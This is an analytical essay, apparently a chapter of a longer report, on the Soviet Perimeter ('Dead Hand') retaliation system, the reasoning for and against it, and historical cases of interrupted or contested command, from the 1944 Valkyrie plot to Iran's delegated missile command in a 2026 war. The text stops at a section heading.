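Blair wrote in 1993 that only "a small team" had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". Hoffman describes three duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. Yarynich thought their presence mattered a great deal, and Beudot quotes him calling the crew a "last layer of sanity". Yarynich believed that the officers might refuse even during a nuclear attack, because retaliating would have little point when half the globe was already destroyed.

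The two descriptions have different implications for how many people could stop a launch. If three officers had the right to decide, refusal was part of their job. If they only carried out mechanical steps, as Blair described, they had no authority to refuse, but one of them could still have prevented a launch by disobeying. Blair later moved closer to Hoffman's view, and by 2007 he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

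Hoffman doubted that the officers' freedom to refuse would make much difference. He wrote that a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button" once the conditions had been met. Thompson (2009), in *Wired*, imagined an officer alone underground with timers running, evidence all around him that the enemy had destroyed his country, and a checklist he had been trained to follow. He asked Yarynich what he would do in that position. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

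The officers would also have struggled to tell whether an alarm was false, because their evidence of an attack would have been the same sensor readings and dead communication lines that had just given them authority. They could still have refused to launch because they thought revenge was pointless.

It is also unclear how many of the three crew members had to agree. Any one of them could have started a war if each could launch alone, or blocked a launch if all three had to act together. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, took Thompson's article to mean that authority would pass to "a single man" with a launch button. On that reading, an attack on the Soviet leadership would have left the decision to one fairly junior officer.

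Some of the former officials described a system with no such officer. Korobushin told interviewers in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Kataev said six months later that a decision-maker at the centre would first remove a block on launching, and that sensors attached to each command rocket would then fire it when they detected a nuclear strike. Neither man mentioned a check for lost communications in his recorded answers. Without such a check, the rockets could have launched while the leaders were alive and able to object.

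Surikov told almost the opposite story in September 1993. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensors and the automatic trigger, and that the director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry had approved the design. But he said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told the interviewers that the system was in place. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

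Danilevich supported Surikov. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes the study's summary of his view that the Soviets considered such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and halted their development. It leaves open whether the automatic trigger ever became operational.

Much of this testimony may be consistent, given the dates. Akhromeev became head of the General Staff in September 1984, two months before the test and a few months before Perimeter entered service. He may have approved the command rockets and a crewed bunker while rejecting the version in which sensors alone could fire the rockets. Hoffman likewise reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system and abandoned it as crazy.

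This explanation requires Korobushin and Kataev to have been wrong, or to have described a design as though it were in service. Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate, because he wanted to show that killing Soviet leaders would have been "futile". He brought up the Dead Hand when asked about an American plan that threatened them. Surikov's account is somewhat more credible because he was admitting that his own invention had not been approved. But Korobushin had run the Rocket Forces' control systems, and it is hard to see how he could have been mistaken about whether one of them existed.

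The table compares the accounts at the moment when Perimeter is active and its sensors have detected an attack.

| Account | Who must act for the launch to go ahead? | Who in the bunker could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin and Kataev | Nobody | Nobody |
| Blair in 1993 | A small team carrying out set steps | A team member who disobeyed |
| Hoffman and Yarynich | Duty officers, three in Hoffman's account | The officers, by deciding not to launch |
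| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reading Thompson | One officer | That officer |

The accounts agree that Perimeter could not launch anything until someone activated it, but they differ about who could do so. Blair names the General Staff, Hoffman describes the Soviet leader pressing a button, and Kataev spoke only of a "decision maker at the center".

The difference matters less for deliberate misuse than it may seem. Blair wrote that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, whatever the public believed about their presidents' codes. Generals with those codes had no need to trick Perimeter. The greater danger was that leaders would activate the system during a crisis by sincere mistake, leaving only a handful of people, or nobody, between sensor readings and a full nuclear strike.

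### A reason to wait

The best argument for Perimeter is that it could have prevented a nuclear war that began by mistake. By Korobushin's figures, a leader would have had a little over ten minutes to think. Soviet satellites could detect an American missile attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the Rocket Forces treated it as confirmed only when radar picked it up, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. A launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, which Kataev believed were meant for the leaders in Moscow, had a much shorter distance to fly.

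A leader warned of an attack could wait for proof and risk being killed before he could respond, or fire immediately and risk starting a war over a false alarm. With Perimeter, he could instead switch the system on and wait. It would stand down if the warning was false and no bombs exploded. If the attack was real, he would die, but the missiles would still be launched.

On this view, Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders as well as American ones. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves". *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, which excerpts the same Thompson article, quotes Yarynich praising the system for similar reasons: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, might have welcomed that. Burr and Savranskaya recount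 Danilevich's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to retaliate for a simulated attack that had killed 80 million citizens. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

A simple calculation shows how the argument works. Let p be the probability, in the leader's judgement, that the warning is real. Let C be the harm he expects from launching on a false warning, and L the loss he expects if the attack is real and he waits too long to retaliate. Launching at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. He does better by launching when

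**p > C / (C + L)**

If he considers the two outcomes equally bad, he launches whenever he thinks the warning is more likely than not to be real. Now suppose he believes that Perimeter would retaliate for him with probability r. Waiting then costs only p(1 − r)L, and the threshold becomes

**p > C / (C + (1 − r)L)**

With r at 90 per cent and the outcomes still equally bad, he should launch only if he is at least 91 per cent sure. If he trusts Perimeter completely, he should never launch on a warning alone.

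The calculation leaves out moral objections to retaliation, which would give a leader even more reason to wait. It also leaves out the chance that Perimeter itself fires by mistake. But it shows that the benefit depends on what the Soviet leader believes about the system, so the Americans do not need to know that it exists.

Secrecy weakens the argument that Perimeter deterred an American attack more than the argument that it made Soviet leaders less likely to fire early. Perimeter could not deter an American president who did not know it existed, and Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity". Thompson reports that Soviet officials feared the Americans would find a way to disable it if they learned of it. After disclosure, a leader who suspected sabotage would have trusted Perimeter less and been readier to fire early.

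Whether Soviet leaders trusted the system enough to wait is much less certain. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that truly knowledgeable military and civilian leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis. Korobushin denied that his country would have started a nuclear war, but he too described forces built to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. Kalashnikov said in 1993 that improvements to the central command system had not made retaliation after a first strike much more likely to succeed.

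The command rockets made it safer for leaders to wait, but they could also have made a hasty launch easier. Kataev said that if the leadership decided to launch but had too little time for the normal procedure, the rockets would carry its order directly to the missiles.

### False readings and real crises

A false alarm in September 1983 shows what Perimeter might have guarded against. Soviet early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes how Petrov, the duty officer, dismissed the warning and breached his instructions by not reporting it to his superiors. He said 30 years later that if he had passed it on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

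That alarm could not have triggered Perimeter by itself, even if the system had been active, because no bomb had exploded. This supports the builders' case, since waiting for explosions is a better test than trusting a satellite's report of launches. However, a warning like the one Petrov received might have led the General Staff to switch Perimeter on.

The interviewers asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off. "The system is not on," he answered. "It is to be activated only during a crisis." That restriction would reduce the danger in normal times but not during a crisis, when a mistake would be most likely to start a war. Kataev added that his department had regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. He did not say that anyone had activated the Dead Hand then, but if officials could see several years as a crisis,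 the restriction might not have kept the system off for long.

The testimony also leaves unclear whether the sensors had to detect several signals together or only one. Korobushin said that the trigger required a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, which an earthquake could not produce. Kataev listed light, seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density. He may have been summarizing loosely, but if any one of these had been enough, a natural event might have fired the rockets.

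Even perfect sensors could not have distinguished a full-scale attack from a single missile launched by accident. One warhead on Moscow might have destroyed the General Staff, cut its communications and produced every sign of a nuclear explosion. Perimeter would then have ordered a massive strike even though the rest of the country was intact. In 1968, Johnson's advisers had proposed changing the American instructions to allow a limited response, in order to remove a similar danger.

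Soviet leaders might have wanted the same freedom to choose how to respond. In public, they threatened to answer even one American nuclear weapon with their full force. Danilevich said that this was propaganda and that "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". If the leaders had been killed, that discussion could not have taken place, and the crew in the bunker could only have launched or done nothing.

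Blair concluded that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. In the same few hours of a crisis, switching Perimeter on made a leader less likely to launch on a false warning, as its builders argued, but also made the forces more likely to launch after a misleading explosion, as Blair warned. Which effect was larger depended on how often each kind of error would occur, which the Soviet Union never learned.

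### The American version

Blair wrote that the United States had its own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". He meant predelegation, which he presumed was still in force. Commanders could use it in conditions much like Perimeter's.

The comparison holds well for the trigger, though the Soviet version was stricter in one respect. The sequence Yarynich described required both explosions and a loss of communications, whereas the American order to the Atlantic commander let him assume an attack if all his communications had failed.

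The two countries differed more in whom they trusted. The United States gave authority to several senior officers, who could each weigh the evidence, and some of their weapons were on bombers that could be recalled. The Soviet Union kept authority at the centre until a crisis, then released it to one station, whose order would go to missiles that could not be recalled. One American commander could panic and misuse his authority while his colleagues stayed calm, but a fault in the Soviet station could have sent the same mistaken order to every missile within range of the command rockets.

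Danilevich pointed out to his interviewer that the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but he accepted that someone had to decide to launch them. Blair wanted both countries to give up their arrangements. He called on the American president to revoke any permission to launch without civilian approval, take nuclear forces off alert and store warheads separately from missiles. He expected resistance from the armed forces of both countries.

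### What is known of Perimeter today

The clearest official statement came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that Perimeter was operational. His statement did not settle how much of the system is automatic.

Other remarks carry less authority. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the missile forces, warned that Perimeter might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range land-based missiles. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, mentioned the Dead Hand as a threat during an online quarrel with President Trump, but gave no new information about the system. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

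ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quoted Thompson's claim in 2009 that the system was still in place but "on lower alert". Korobushin had said in 1992 that it was switched off outside a crisis, but Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians kept it on combat alert at all times. Korobushin and Blair could both be right if crews keep the equipment ready while the General Staff withholds the activation message.

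Thompson also asked former CIA director James Woolsey about the story. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," Woolsey said. Even Yarynich was no longer sure what controls the crew had, and he told Thompson that the launch button might by then be a key or some other secure switch because engineers kept upgrading the system.

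## Incidents in which command was interrupted or contested

As far as anyone outside Russia knows, no Perimeter crew ever had to decide whether to launch, so Yarynich could only guess what he would have done. Other officials have had to decide whom to obey while their leader was wounded, isolated or out of contact. Four well-known incidents are too few to show how often this happens, and they are famous partly because so much went wrong. None involved a nuclear attack, but witness accounts, tapes and logs record in detail what people believed at the time, who tried to take charge and who obeyed.

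### Berlin, 20 July 1944

In July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and seize power using an emergency plan he had approved. The plan, Valkyrie, began as a way to raise reinforcements quickly after the army's heavy losses in the winter of 1941–42. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes how General Friedrich Olbricht, a senior staff officer in Berlin who opposed the regime, extended it to cover unrest inside Germany. According to HistoryNet, Olbricht persuaded Hitler that the millions of foreign labourers and prisoners of war in the country might revolt. The Reserve Army, made up of trainees, cadets and lightly wounded soldiers, would put down any revolt. Its regional commanders reported their strength to Olbricht's staff every Friday, so the plotters knew which troops they could call on.

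Apart from Hitler, only General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Reserve Army, could lawfully activate Valkyrie. Fromm knew that officers around him were plotting, but he neither joined nor reported them. The plotters could bypass him once Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg became his chief of staff, because they could then issue orders in Fromm's name from his headquarters. The post also allowed Stauffenberg to attend Hitler's briefings.

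They also wrote secret additions to the plan. *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the first message, which announced that Hitler was dead and that "an unscrupulous clique of party leaders" was trying to seize power. The message also gave the army control of the police, the civil authorities and the Nazi party. A second message ordered the arrest of regional party leaders and senior officers of the SS, the party's armed force. The soldiers who carried out these orders would believe they were stopping a coup.

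On 15 July Stauffenberg took a bomb to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and his colleagues in Berlin sent out the first alarm orders before he was due to set it off. He did not set it off, and they had to pass the alarm off as an exercise. Heinemann (2020) explains in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* that they could not risk another early alarm after this. On 20 July they therefore lost hours they had meant to use.

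The bomb went off at 12.42 pm and killed four people, but Hitler escaped with slight injuries. Stauffenberg, who had to both carry out the assassination and lead the coup, spent much of the afternoon travelling back to Berlin. By the time he told Fromm that Hitler was dead, Fromm had already telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel in East Prussia and learned that Hitler was alive. Fromm refused to take part and declared Stauffenberg under arrest. The plotters arrested Fromm instead and continued to send orders.

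At first some units obeyed. Major Otto Remer, a fanatical Nazi who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, received the alarm shortly after 4 pm and sent his men to seal off the government quarter. One of his officers, Hans Hagen, grew suspicious and went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who told him about the bomb. Hagen then brought Remer to Goebbels. When Remer still had doubts, Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, who gave him command of all the troops in Berlin. By about 7 pm Remer's battalion, the unit the plotters most needed, had turned against them.

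On July 20, 1944, the radio reported from 5 pm that Hitler had survived, but Stauffenberg was still telling the military districts at 9.05 pm that he had died. The plotters had no access to the radio stations, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*. Most of Germany's military districts received the two conflicting reports together, and most commanders waited. Officers in Paris arrested the SS and the secret police, and commanders in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders. At the plotters' headquarters, a signals officer began to delay their messages.

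Late that evening, staff officers who had known nothing of the plot overpowered its leaders and freed Fromm, who had four of the leaders shot at about midnight. By then Hitler had replaced Fromm with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and forbidden anyone to carry out Fromm's orders, so Fromm, like the plotters, was giving orders without authority.

Insiders faked the trigger and put armed men on the streets of the capital for up to two hours before the men's commander learned the truth. They could do this because recipients of the orders saw only a message with a senior officer's name on it. Jander writes that the plotters relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". Under the weakest-path rule, the trigger added no protection, because the same small group faked it and acted on it.

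The plot failed because the plotters could not control the evidence that came through Keitel's telephone line, the radio and Hitler's own voice. If the bomb had killed Hitler, their lie about the party leaders would have taken much longer to disprove. Jander thinks several discontented generals would then have joined them, because Hitler's death would have freed soldiers from their personal oath to him. The checks that stopped the plot protect whoever holds authority, and in this case they kept a genocidal dictator in power.

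### Washington, 30 March 1981

John Hinckley shot President Reagan in Washington at about 2.30 pm. Nobody was trying to seize power, but doctors soon took Reagan into surgery, and Vice President George Bush was flying over Texas in a plane with no secure voice link. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, gathered senior officials in the White House Situation Room and put a tape recorder on the table. The Hoover Institution (2001) published his account with extracts from the tapes.

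Officials did not know whether Hinckley had acted alone. The Pentagon reported more Soviet submarines than usual off the East Coast, and a missile from the nearest could have reached its target about two minutes sooner than normal. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought the shooting was probably an isolated incident but did not want to risk being wrong.

Weinberger and Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, both claimed to be in charge. At about 3.30 pm Edwin Meese, a senior aide to Reagan, called from the hospital and "reaffirmed" that the "national command authority" rested with Weinberger until Bush returned. Haig told a colleague that "the helm is right here" and that this meant his own chair, "constitutionally". He then told reporters, "I am in control here, in the White House," and said that the Constitution placed the secretary of state directly after the vice president.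 The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate came before him. Haig also said that he was acting only until Bush arrived and would consult him if anything came up. Later that afternoon he insisted on the telephone that he had not been talking about succession.

The officials thought of the Speaker as someone who could reassure the public. In *March 30, 1981*, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's annotated transcript of one tape, someone reports that the Speaker is ready to visit the hospital and come out saying that Reagan is "in great shape". Nobody in that exchange mentions that the Speaker was next in line after Bush.

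Weinberger's claim was also legally weak, because his place in the chain of command did not make him commander in chief while Reagan was unconscious. Meese's instruction resembles the 1964 notes that put power "in McNamara's hands", and may have been based on a secret predelegation. The White House lawyer, Fred Fielding, was preparing papers for a temporary transfer to Bush, but the procedure he described required Reagan's signature, and Reagan was under anaesthetic. Bush and a majority of the cabinet could have made the transfer without Reagan. *Ignoring Section 4* (Safire, 1983) describes Fielding presenting the papers to Haig and Bush's chief of staff at 4.30 pm. The transfer never took place, so for several hours the only person with a clear right to order a nuclear strike was unconscious.

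Weinberger used the authority he claimed by having bomber crews move from their quarters to their planes, which would save about four minutes if they had to take off. Haig did not know this and told reporters that there were no alert measures. He learned that he had misled them when he returned to the Situation Room. When Weinberger said that he held command authority until Bush arrived, Haig replied, "You'd better read the Constitution."

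The officials could not agree on what Weinberger had ordered. American forces use a five-step readiness scale called Defcon, on which 5 is the lowest level and 1 the highest. In the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's transcript, an official asks whether the alert meant Defcon 3 or 4 and is told no, "Probably Defcon 2, I guess." Weinberger later agreed with Allen that the forces were still at Defcon 5, although Allen notes that the bomber force's normal level was 4. In his own account, published in Time as *Alexander Haig*, Haig wrote that he began to suspect that Weinberger "did not know what he had done".

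There was more than one nuclear "football", the briefcase that lets a president identify himself to the Pentagon and choose among war plans. One was near Bush, and Allen had a duplicate fetched from a closet in the military aide's office. He told CBS News that it stayed under his papers all afternoon. Possessing it did not authorize him to use it. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) says that in Kennedy's time the case may not have contained launch codes, only the information needed to authenticate an order. When Kennedy was shot in 1963, the Pentagon was alarmed because it did not know where the officer carrying the case had gone.

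Vice President Bush reached the White House at about 7 pm, and doctors expected Reagan to recover. Bush's arrival ended the dispute before anyone needed an order that only a president could give.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

In August 1991, Soviet officials deliberately cut off their president, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. The group trying to depose him included his defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. About a hundred metres from his house, three officers were looking after the Cheget, the briefcase through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the evidence that the officers and their superiors gave to prosecutors.

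At 4.32 pm on 18 August 1991, the equipment used by the officers responsible for Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase signalled that it had lost all its links, and their television went blank. They could still reach a nearby exchange by radio telephone, but staff there blamed "a breakdown" and soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer in charge that the lines were meant to be off, that they would stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The KGB ran the president's telephone lines and supplied his guards, so it could isolate him without interfering with the missiles or their crews.

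In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that connected the president to the nuclear forces. He learned of the failure after 5 pm, asked someone to look into it and went home, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he understood "what kind of a rock-slide" it was. The relief crew at Foros doubted the committee's claim that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, because he had been due to fly to Moscow that day.

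Vice President Gennady Yanaev claimed the presidency. According to Blair's research, cited by Tsypkin, Soviet rules provided a reserve Cheget for the legal successor if a president died or left office. But only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that the military did so. Yanaev's claim depended on a parliament that might not support him, and Boris Yeltsin, the elected leader of the Russian republic, was openly resisting the coup. Officers who gave Yanaev the briefcase risked having to answer to Gorbachev or Yeltsin a few days later.

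The defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, already had working briefcases of their own. Yazov was one of the plotters. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev as a supporter of the plot too, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected a story that said the same, because nobody had established it and Gorbachev denied it.

Senior officers seem to have disabled all the briefcases. In Tsypkin's account, operators in Moscow deactivated Yazov's and Moiseyev's after losing contact with Gorbachev's. The heads of the Rocket Forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes himself and made all three briefcases useless, a claim that served his interests once the coup had failed. The General Staff recalled the crew from Foros,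 and on the evening of 19 August they flew to Moscow in Gorbachev's plane with his terminal, whose memory had been erased.

The witnesses disagree about whether the country could still have launched its missiles. Boldyrev testified that the command system could not work without the president's terminal. But Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the defence industry, said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president's permission, and the chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the generals had been in control throughout. These accounts can be reconciled if, as The Moscow Times reported, the briefcase sent the president's authorisation while the military held the separate codes that made the missiles able to fire. In that case, switching off the briefcases kept Yanaev from authorising a strike but did not restrain the generals.

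The coup collapsed after three days, and Gorbachev regained his link when he returned to Moscow early on 22 August. On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked him who had controlled the weapons in the meantime. The National Security Archive (2021), which published a record of their talk, notes that Nunn "was not reassured". Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and a separate agency took over guarding senior officials. His successor, Vladimir Putin, added government communications to that agency, which answers only to the president. This makes it harder for the main security service to cut a president off, but one smaller agency now controls both his bodyguards and his telephone lines.

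### Washington, 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon while President George W. Bush was in Florida. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found that the normal chain of command, from the president through the defence secretary, barely worked that day. After the plane hit the Pentagon at 9.37, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, went to the parking lot to help with the rescue. Staff in the command centre were looking for him at 9.46, and he did not join their conference call until shortly before 10.30. He spoke briefly to Bush soon after 10, but they did not discuss shooting down airliners. Bush's calls to Vice President Dick Cheney, who was in a shelter under the White House, kept cutting off.

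Between 10.10 and 10.15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles from Washington and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney agreed, and agreed again when the aide reported that it was 60 miles away. The plane was United 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03. The Secret Service was relying on a projection of its route and did not know that it was down. At about 10.30 Cheney repeated the order after hearing of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

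Cheney was not in the chain of command, but he and Bush both said that Bush had approved shooting down hijacked planes in a call a few minutes before Cheney gave the order. The 9/11 Commission found no written record of that call, although two people near Cheney were taking notes, and it described the surviving records as incomplete. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had heard nothing about the call and suggested that Cheney phone Bush to confirm the order. Bush confirmed it at 10.18. If the first call never took place, Cheney ordered a passenger plane shot down several minutes before anyone authorised it.

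The head of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, may already have had the authority to order a shootdown on 9/11. The 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record* concludes that the legal basis for the shootdown order was probably not a statute. Standing rules appeared to let NORAD's commander declare an aircraft hostile and order its destruction himself. These rules resembled Eisenhower's air-defence predelegation and assumed an attack from abroad. The commander gave no such order, and the Commission thought it unlikely that he would have done so without word from Washington.

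Cheney's shoot-down order reached NORAD's north-eastern headquarters by instant message at 10.31, at least 16 minutes after he first gave it. The officers there did not pass it on, because they were unsure what it meant or how pilots should carry it out. The fighter pilots over Washington had orders only to identify suspicious aircraft. At 10.39 Cheney mistakenly told Rumsfeld that the pilots had received his order and had already shot down "a couple of aircraft".

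A second group of fighters, circling Washington at the same time as the first, had much wider permission to shoot. A Secret Service agent with a telephone at each ear relayed instructions, said to come from Cheney, to General David Wherley of the local Air National Guard. Wherley told pilots who took off from 10.42 to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney said they did not know about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

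At 9.59 an officer at the White House also asked the Pentagon conference to implement "continuity of government measures" and to send fighters to protect Bush's plane and Washington. According to the log in the 9/11 Commission's memorandum, one airborne command post had taken off by 9.43, and another launch was ordered from the White House shelter at 10.12. These steps prepared for the loss of the president but did not transfer the presidency, because Bush was alive and could still be reached intermittently.

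No fighter shot down an airliner on 11 September 2001. United 93 crashed after its passengers fought the hijackers, before any shootdown order went out. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plane could otherwise have reached Washington between 10.13 and 10.23. NORAD's officers maintained that they would have stopped it, but at 10.10 the pilots over the city were told that they had no permission to shoot.

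### Triggers, rivals and refusals

The leader was alive in all four incidents, so a fallback that treated his silence as proof of death would have been wrong each time. The choice of cases exaggerates this pattern, because there is less to dispute when everyone can see that the leader is dead. When Kennedy died in 1963, officials knew within hours that Johnson was president. A surprise attack on a capital would leave much less evidence than a shooting in front of witnesses, so officials would be more likely to have to guess whether the leader was alive.

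The outcome of both plots also depended heavily on who controlled communications. The Berlin plotters could send orders but failed to silence the radio or cut every telephone line to Hitler. The KGB cut Gorbachev off completely, but generals in Moscow did not believe its story about a rock slide. Requiring evidence from channels run by different organisations makes a trigger harder to fake but slower to confirm. On 11 September, the separate conference calls mostly spread confusion.

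In Washington, Haig based his claim to authority on a mistaken version of the line of succession, Weinberger on the chain of command, and Cheney on a conversation that nobody could document. None of them was plotting to seize power. In 1981, people in the Situation Room did not stop to read the written rules. A reserve quorum would have the same difficulty if its members had never practised finding out who was alive and whose vote counted.

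Subordinates sought confirmation or held back in every case, though seldom because they thought an order was illegal. Fromm and most of the German district commanders wanted to know whether Hitler was alive before they took sides. The Soviet service chiefs doubted that the coup would succeed. NORAD's officers were confused. Such officers might have obeyed a plot that looked more likely to win. A government that replaced them with AI systems would lose even this uncertain protection.

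Their caution also took time that a nuclear crisis might not allow. Remer took nearly three hours to discover that he was serving the wrong side, far longer than a president under missile attack would have to decide. NORAD's officers held back an order that rested partly on false reports, which may have protected the crew of the medical helicopter. But if United 93 had still been flying, the same hesitation could have let it reach the Capitol or the White House.

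## Delegated command in the 2026 war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 an American and Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and strikes on the same day killed several of the country's top military commanders. Iran's forces kept firing, partly because the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the Islamic Republic and controls its ballistic missiles, had already given junior commanders permission to fight without orders from Tehran.

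The war is a rare case in which a state used predelegated authority after a real decapitation. The predelegated authority replaced that of a single leader, not a quorum. Mahroug (2026), in *Iran*, notes that the constitution allows only the supreme leader to declare war and mobilise the armed forces. The Guards answered directly to him.

### Mosaic defence

General Mohammad Ali Jafari introduced a plan called "mosaic defence" in 2005, after American forces invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guards at an American policy organisation, told Reuters that they had watched Iraq's forces collapse in 2003 and wanted each province to be able to defend itself. Jafari became the Guards' commander in 2007 and divided them into 31 provincial corps the next year. According to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel*, each corps could conduct operations in its own zone without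 permission from the centre.

Jafari was preparing for a ground invasion. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes a plan to base the Guards' ground forces in towns and cities, where they would fight a guerrilla war against American troops. Jafari also used the dispersed units to suppress protests, so the plan strengthened both the provinces' defences and the government's hold on them.

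No army invaded Iran in 2026, and it fought mainly with missiles and drones, for which it had made similar arrangements. Ynet reports that Iran had split its ballistic missile force into dozens of commands with some independence, spread its weapons around the country and stored many of them deep underground. Local commanders therefore had weapons available as well as permission to fire them.

The Guards also planned for the deaths of commanders. Reza Talaeinik, the deputy defence minister, said on 3 March that every commander had named successors across three ranks, so that a replacement could step in at once. Until the new commander could reach them, units could fight under instructions they had been given in advance.

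In June 2025, before such measures were fully in place, Israel tried to kill Iran's main commanders within 48 hours. Iran still fired between 370 and 550 ballistic missiles over 12 days, but its salvos became smaller and less coordinated. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) attributes this decline partly to the loss of launchers and partly to the loss of generals. It argues that Iran put its dispersed command fully into practice only in 2026, because it had learned from the earlier war and had seen American forces gathering in the region.

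Iran has not published the instructions it gave its commanders, so it is unclear whether they had to have evidence of an attack or try to contact their superiors before acting, as the American retaliation orders of about 1959 required. Reuters' sources said that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack, but did not say what an officer had to establish before using it. Michael Connell, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, had warned years earlier that the decentralised structure could lead to unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf.

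### The strikes and the launches that followed

The first day's strikes killed Khamenei along with the defence minister, the chief of the armed forces' general staff and the Guards' commander, Mohammad Pakpour. The strike on Khamenei also wounded his son Mojtaba and killed Mojtaba's wife. In March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence policy. Mahroug counts about 40 senior figures killed in the war. At a briefing on 8 April, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets and destroyed more than 2,000 command-and-control sites (CNN, *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached*, 2026).

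Iran began firing at neighbouring countries almost as soon as the war started. The United Arab Emirates, which lies across the Gulf from Iran and hosts American forces, gave some of the most detailed counts. The figure for 28 February comes from Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, and the April figures come from Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026), which collected official statements.

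| Date | Missiles fired at the UAE | Drones fired at the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 137 | 209 |
| 2 April | 19 | 26 |
| 3 April | 22 | 47 |
| 4 April | 23 | 56 |
| 5 April | 10 | 50 |
| 6 April | 14 | 19 |
| 7 April | 1 | 11 |
| 8 April (ceasefire) | 17 | 35 |

The April numbers are minimums, because on several days the UAE also reported attacks without giving figures. By 8 April it had counted 563 missiles and 2,256 drones, so about a quarter of the missiles had arrived on the first day. Across the region, Iran fired hundreds of missiles in the first 48 hours, but only a few dozen a day by the end of the first week. The rate rose again later in March, though the barrages stayed fairly small. *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 22 April Iran had launched about 5,185 drones, 2,184 ballistic missiles and 59 cruise missiles.

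Iran kept fighting after its leadership was killed, but it is harder to tell how much of that was due to predelegation. Buried launchers and quick replacements would have helped even if every order had still come from Tehran. The smaller salvos do not show that command had failed, since American and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers throughout. On 8 April Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, called Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed", but CNN's correspondent said that Iran had kept roughly half of its launching capability and thousands of attack drones.

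### Who chose the targets?

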